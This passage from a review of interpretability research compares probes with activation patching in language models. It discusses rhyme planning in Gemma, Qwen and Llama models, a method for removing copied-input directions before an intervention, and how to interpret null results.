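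Both states should therefore come from sentences on the same topic. In the earlier example, the topic continues 90% of the time after one kind of hidden state and 70% of the time after the other. Replacing a 70% state with a 90% state makes the model 20 percentage points more likely to continue the topic if it uses the difference between the states, and no more likely otherwise. The researcher would need about 60 continuations with each kind of state for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

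### Rhymes that the probe can read and the model may ignore

*Where's the Plan?* combined probes with patching to study rhyming couplets. As a negative control, it trained probes on the models' own continuations of 1,000 general texts. The top-five accuracy of these probes fell to the level of the unigram baseline by eight tokens ahead.

For the couplets, the researchers supplied the first line and let the model write the second. A probe predicted the last word of the second line from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier. In Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, this probe did far better than the general-text probe at that distance. It also did better than probes on the opening tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. Among the Gemma-3 models, its lead over a probe on the first token of the new line grew from 11 percentage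 points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

The comparison with general text doesn't show that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The last word of the first line leaves few likely rhymes, so a probe that detects "fright" can learn that "night" often rhymes with it. A baseline that predicts the second rhyme word from the first would measure this advantage, but the study does not report one. The researchers recognise the related problem that the line break may encode the rhyme simply because it attends to the rhyme word.

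They then used patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and generated 20 continuations for each pair. The table gives the share of continuations that rhymed with the last word of the other line in the pair when the researchers replaced the states of every layer at one position.

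| Model | States replaced at the rhyme word | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing the hidden states at the line break clearly affected the rhyme in only one of the 14 models tested, Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the coming rhyme from those states, but replacing them almost never changed it. These two models apparently used the earlier rhyme word directly when generating the rhyme.

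Patching single layers of Gemma-3-27B showed that information about the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing the state at the rhyme word changed the rhyme in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Replacing the state at the line break began to change the rhyme there, and at layer 33 it did so in 63% of continuations. Five attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions, accounted for most of this effect. When the researchers replaced only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of continuations.

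The contrast between the models is large, but the estimates for Gemma-3-27B are rough. With only five pairs, the 95% interval around 63% runs from 48% to 78%. Inserting zeros or states from an unrelated sentence had almost no effect, but the researchers report this check only at the rhyme word. At the line break, replacing randomly chosen heads also had no effect.

The hidden state at the line break in Gemma-3-27B may hold a word already selected for the end of the next line, or only the sound of the word before the break. Replacing the whole state would change either one, so the experiment shows that Gemma uses rhyme information at the line break but not that this information is about a particular future word.

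### Removing the copy before the intervention

Merin tried to separate a computed value from copies of its inputs by replacing only part of the hidden state. The method averages the hidden states for each possible value, and the differences between these averages give the directions that encode it. It then removes from these directions any overlap with those that encode the copied inputs. With h as the original state and h′ as the state from the other text, the new state is

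h + P(h′ − h),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the remaining directions. Replacing the same number of random directions serves as a control, and replacing the whole state shows whether the model uses anything at that position.

In one test, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The model had to identify the country but never wrote the country's name. In another test, it solved problems such as a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, writing the sub-answer b before the answer a. The table shows how often each replacement gave the output expected from the other text.

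| Value and position | Whole state | Copied input only | Value, copy included | Value, copy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, at the city's name | 85% | 0% | 79% | 79% |
| Country, at the last token | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| b, at the end of its equation | 96% | 96% | 30% | 2% |

At the city's name, the model uses the country, and the copied name has no effect. At the last token, a simple readout identifies the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 on, but replacing the country there has no effect, and neither does replacing the whole state up to layer 20. As with the rhymes, a value can be easy to read at a position where the model doesn't use it.

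In the arithmetic experiment, the directions for b change the written sub-answer in 30% of cases when the copy is left in and in 2% when it is removed. The last token of b's equation is one of its two digits, so most of the effect came from replacing that digit. A researcher who didn't remove the copy might conclude that the model had computed b early.

This is relevant to a claim by Kudo and colleagues (2026) that language models compute sub-answers only while writing out their reasoning. When Merin repeated their experiment, a standard probe applied before the written reasoning began identified b 64% of the time. Neither that score nor the 30% effect is clear evidence of an early sub-answer, though both suggest one.

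### Objections to removing directions and to null results

The removal may discard real signal. A model could encode a sum partly along the same directions as the digits it adds, and removing the digits would then weaken or destroy the sum. To address this, Merin reports how much of the value's directions remains and tests the method on cases where the model certainly uses the value.

For the country, 99% remained after the removal. For b in the problems with written reasoning, 75% to 85% remained. In small transformers trained from scratch, the method found a used value in all five models when at least 55% remained, but it was unreliable below that. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, without writing b, Merin also had to remove the final answer's directions, which left only 35% to 54%. Merin accepts that those results provide little evidence.

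A follow-up avoided this loss by pairing problems with the same final answer but different values of b. The answer's directions therefore did not have to be removed, and 85% of b's directions remained. If the model used the other problem's b, it would combine that value with the first problem's remaining number and write an answer that matches neither problem. Replacing b's directions produced this answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 88% for the copied digit and 87% for the whole state. The 4% was above the rate for random directions but fell between the limits set in advance for "used" and "not used".

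Another test replaced the whole hidden state, instead of removing directions from it, with the state from another problem. It did this after every layer, at all five tokens between b's equation and the token just before the answer. If the model carried b forward through those tokens, the answer should then use the other problem's b. This happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, whereas replacing the digit's own token worked in 88% to 90%. The model therefore does not carry b on its own through those positions.

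When the paired problems had different final answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. The model may still form a weak early version of the answer, or of b combined with the remaining number.

More generally, a failed intervention does not prove that the model lacks the information. The model may store it in directions the researcher did not replace, or in several places at once. *Where's the Plan?* replaced the state at the line break but left the original rhyme word in the text, so a model that used both could still have rhymed with that word. The result shows that changing the line break state alone is not enough to change the rhyme, but it does not show that the model never uses that state.

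Merin answers this objection by counting a null result as informative only if the same kind of intervention succeeds where the value is known to matter, at a similar distance and signal strength. If replacing the whole state also has no effect, the test provides no evidence about the particular value. For Ouro-1.4B's unwritten sum, replacing its directions changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions, and Merin leaves open whether the model uses the sum. Sion applies the same principle to probes: when a probe fails to detect information, the result limits only what that probe could have found.

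Successful interventions also have a weakness, because an inserted state may affect the model in a way that the model's own states never do. *Where's the Plan?* says that further experiments would be needed to show that Gemma-3-27B reads the rhyme at the line break during normal text generation.
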